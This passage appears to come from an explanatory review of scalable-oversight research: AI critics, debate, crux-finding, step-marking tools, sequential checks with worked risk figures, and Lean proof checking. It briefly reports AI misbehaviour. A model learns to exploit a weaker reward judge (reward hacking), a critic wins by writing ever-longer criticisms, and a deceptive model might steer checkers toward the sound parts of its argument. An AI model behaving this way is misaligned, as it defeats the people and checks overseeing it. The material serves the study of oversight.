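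*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI research conference. In 320 written comments, people praised the reviews for being thorough and giving advice they could act on, but complained about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and misreadings. Academics can recognise a misreading of work in their own field, but a layperson who received the same review would have had little idea which of its many confident objections mattered.

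Several critics together find more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Saunders and colleagues' critic was more useful on omissions, perhaps because a reader can compare a summary with the full text but has no earlier version of a paper to compare it with. Litvak did not measure false objections, which would also add up when a reader uses several critics.

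### What happens when an AI judge hears a critic

Several recent studies use a weaker AI model as the judge. They are only indirect evidence about people, who get tired and are persuaded by different things than models are, but they suggest when a critic might help.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. For comparison, the researchers had the first model defend its solution with no critic. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with the critic than without it, and judges rejected about as many right solutions either way.

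The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests what the critic says. In these two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving the criticism, which it summarised rather than tested. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

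With a strong critic, a layperson would usually meet the first condition. The second is harder, but the critic can help, for example by naming an input for which a program gives the wrong output. Someone who can't program may then be able to run the program and compare the result with what the task requires, whereas a general claim that the method is unsound would give them nothing to test. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit, so a layperson might need to read only one good criticism.

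Developers could also train critics to persuade a judge, but this brings its own danger. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, while a weaker AI judge decided the rewards. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable as the model learned what the judge would accept. With a critic, they stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

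In early trials, however, the criticisms kept getting longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, although a short limit can also cut out a useful explanation. People may need similar protection, since in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

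### Finding the point of disagreement

Two advisers who disagree can also help by identifying the point they disagree on, called the crux, such as a single premise that one accepts and the other rejects. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, chose difficult exam questions on which two AI advisers had given different answers, one of them right. The advisers then looked for the crux together and could change their answers, whereas in the comparison debates each had to defend its first answer. A weaker AI judge gave the final verdict.

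| What the AI judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two advisers | 57.0% |
| The advisers' search for the crux | 62.1% |

Looking for the crux did much better than debate, but the judges had almost nothing to decide because the advisers ended up agreeing in all but 12 of 619 cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the two advisers ended up agreeing on the right answer. Always accepting the better adviser's first answer would have given 64.6%.

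This method would be risky for lay oversight because it assumes that the advisers are honest and competent. If both settle on a false answer, the judge sees no dispute to look into. A crux would be most useful to a layperson when the advisers can't agree, since it would reduce a long argument to one question they might be able to look up. Twelve cases are too few to show whether that works, even for AI judges.

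### Marking suspect steps

Reasoning can be hard for readers to check simply because it is long. The tool described in *When the Chain Breaks* splits a chain of thought into sentences, works out which earlier steps each one relies on, and colours suspect steps red. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and translates logical steps into formulas so that another program can test whether the conclusion follows. Clicking on a red step shows the evidence against it or the premises behind it.

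The researchers tested the tool on 13 chains that annotators had checked sentence by sentence. On average it marked 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of its marks were correct. When asked directly about each sentence, GPT-5 marked fewer of the wrong steps (66%), but 43% of its marks were correct.

The tool raises so many false alarms by design. It marks a factual claim if its sources conflict or it finds none, and a logical step if the step rests on even a small unstated assumption. This suits a reader who can check the marks, because checking 26 marked steps is much less work than checking all of the roughly 90 checkable steps in an average chain. A reader who accepts the marks without checking them would reject more than two sound steps for every wrong one, and might do better with GPT-5's shorter list.

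Sixteen people from a university tried the tool on two flawed chains of reasoning, one about mathematics and one about baseball. They came from many subjects, but 12 used reasoning models nearly every day. A mathematics student who knew little about AI followed the red lines back from the final answer to a calculation in which the model needed to borrow one from the thousands but did not reduce the digit. Another participant knew machine learning but lacked the baseball knowledge. He noticed that the model first recalled some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as established without finding new evidence. A layperson could recognise that kind of error in any subject.

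Participants rated the tool 6.25 on a seven-point scale for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for helping them judge whether a solution was correct. These ratings don't measure how many errors people found, or whether they would have found fewer in the plain text. Both chains contained errors, so the trial couldn't show whether the false marks would lead people to reject sound reasoning.

*ExCritique* (2026) tests a tool designed to help researchers and practitioners, rather than the public, look through large numbers of AI explanations. In a controlled study, people identified more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short session. This is encouraging, but they may have found more problems merely because the tool made them more suspicious.

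### Reasoning that is easier to follow

A developer can train the model to write reasoning that is easier to check, instead of helping readers with difficult reasoning. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could evaluate. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time also found these solutions easier to check. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, by contrast, training on a weak test produced tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow. Training can therefore make a model's work more or less readable, depending on what it rewards.

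Readable reasoning can still be wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that Kirchner's method is meant to produce reasoning that a reader can follow, and does not directly reward true conclusions. A reader who lacks the knowledge to question a false premise won't notice that it's false just because it is stated clearly.

Splitting an argument among several people also makes each person's task smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step also can't notice what is missing from the whole argument.

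### A conversation as a series of checks

Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks makes a verdict reliable. In their proposal, a person questions a model about one fixed claim, asking for one detail at a time and checking each against something like a record or a calculation. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it only after a preset number of passes.

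The risk depends on two quantities. The first, *q*, is how often a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. The second, *w*, is how often the person performs the check wrongly. A false claim is sure to fail only when the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which has probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

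1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)

With *n* such checks, the chance that a false claim passes them all is at most this number raised to the power *n*. A true claim passes them all with probability at least (1 − *w*)ⁿ, as long as the model always supplies what the person asks for.

Suppose a model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' check tests the product using a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. It exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a wrong product has at most a 51% chance of passing one check (1 − 0.98 × 0.5).

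| Number of checks | Greatest risk of accepting a false claim | Greatest risk of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

Someone who wants the risk of accepting a false claim below 5% and the risk of rejecting a true one no higher than 10% needs to do exactly five checks. Four let too many false claims through, and six may reject too many true ones. If the person makes mistakes in 4% of checks instead of 2%, no number of checks can guarantee both targets. These are worst cases, because the calculation assumes that a mistake always leads to the wrong result, but they show how much depends on people doing simple tasks accurately.

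Several small checks can be safer than one thorough check if they are much easier to perform. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication makes a mistake 6.2% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product that often. Five quick checks reduce this risk to 3.3% but raise the risk of rejecting a correct product from 6.2% to 8.9%. The researchers assumed these error rates for illustration, and nobody has tested the procedure on people.

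### Checks that can expose the error

The matrix check is unusually powerful because it has the same chance of exposing a mistake anywhere in the table. Most arguments have no comparable check. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. An organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the faulty schedule to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker and would find the fault 90% of the time.

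A check is useless if a false claim is certain to pass it (*q* = 1), no matter how carefully or often people perform it. Some of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers may have run such a check when they looked up Lojban words that appeared in both candidate translations. Searching a story for a quotation is a much better check because an invented quotation will fail it, though a genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion.

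Who picks the checks also matters, because a deceptive model can draw attention to the sound parts of its argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the person list the requirements before the conversation starts, choose some at random to check, and use other questions to follow up on anything suspicious. The random checks then keep their known chance of exposing an error, regardless of the model's output. Few laypeople could write such a list for a medical diagnosis, but an expert could write one for many people to use.

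Simulations with AI models as both questioner and answerer suggest what may happen without well-designed checks. In one pairing, a weaker model questioned a stronger one about graduate-level science and could challenge whatever seemed doubtful. It accepted 15% of the false initial answers unchanged and 67% of the true ones. On a harder set of questions, the same pair did no better than chance, and the weaker model accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues think the questioner may have challenged only what it partly understood. A layperson who chooses the questions may well do the same.

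### When a computer does the checking

For some claims, nobody has to follow the reasoning. Hales defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). A computer usually does this checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent programs had checked it. Sutherland reports that one of these programs accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

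The programs can confirm that the proof establishes a certain formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement.

A small slip in a statement can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A short version in Lean looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any layperson can follow that sum, but they would need to know that Lean counts zero as a natural number to notice the problem.

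The mismatch can also be much larger. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said it did. A reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

Machine checking therefore leaves people with a much smaller task, but that task may still require experts. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. A computer has checked the proof, but the mathematician who wrote the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.
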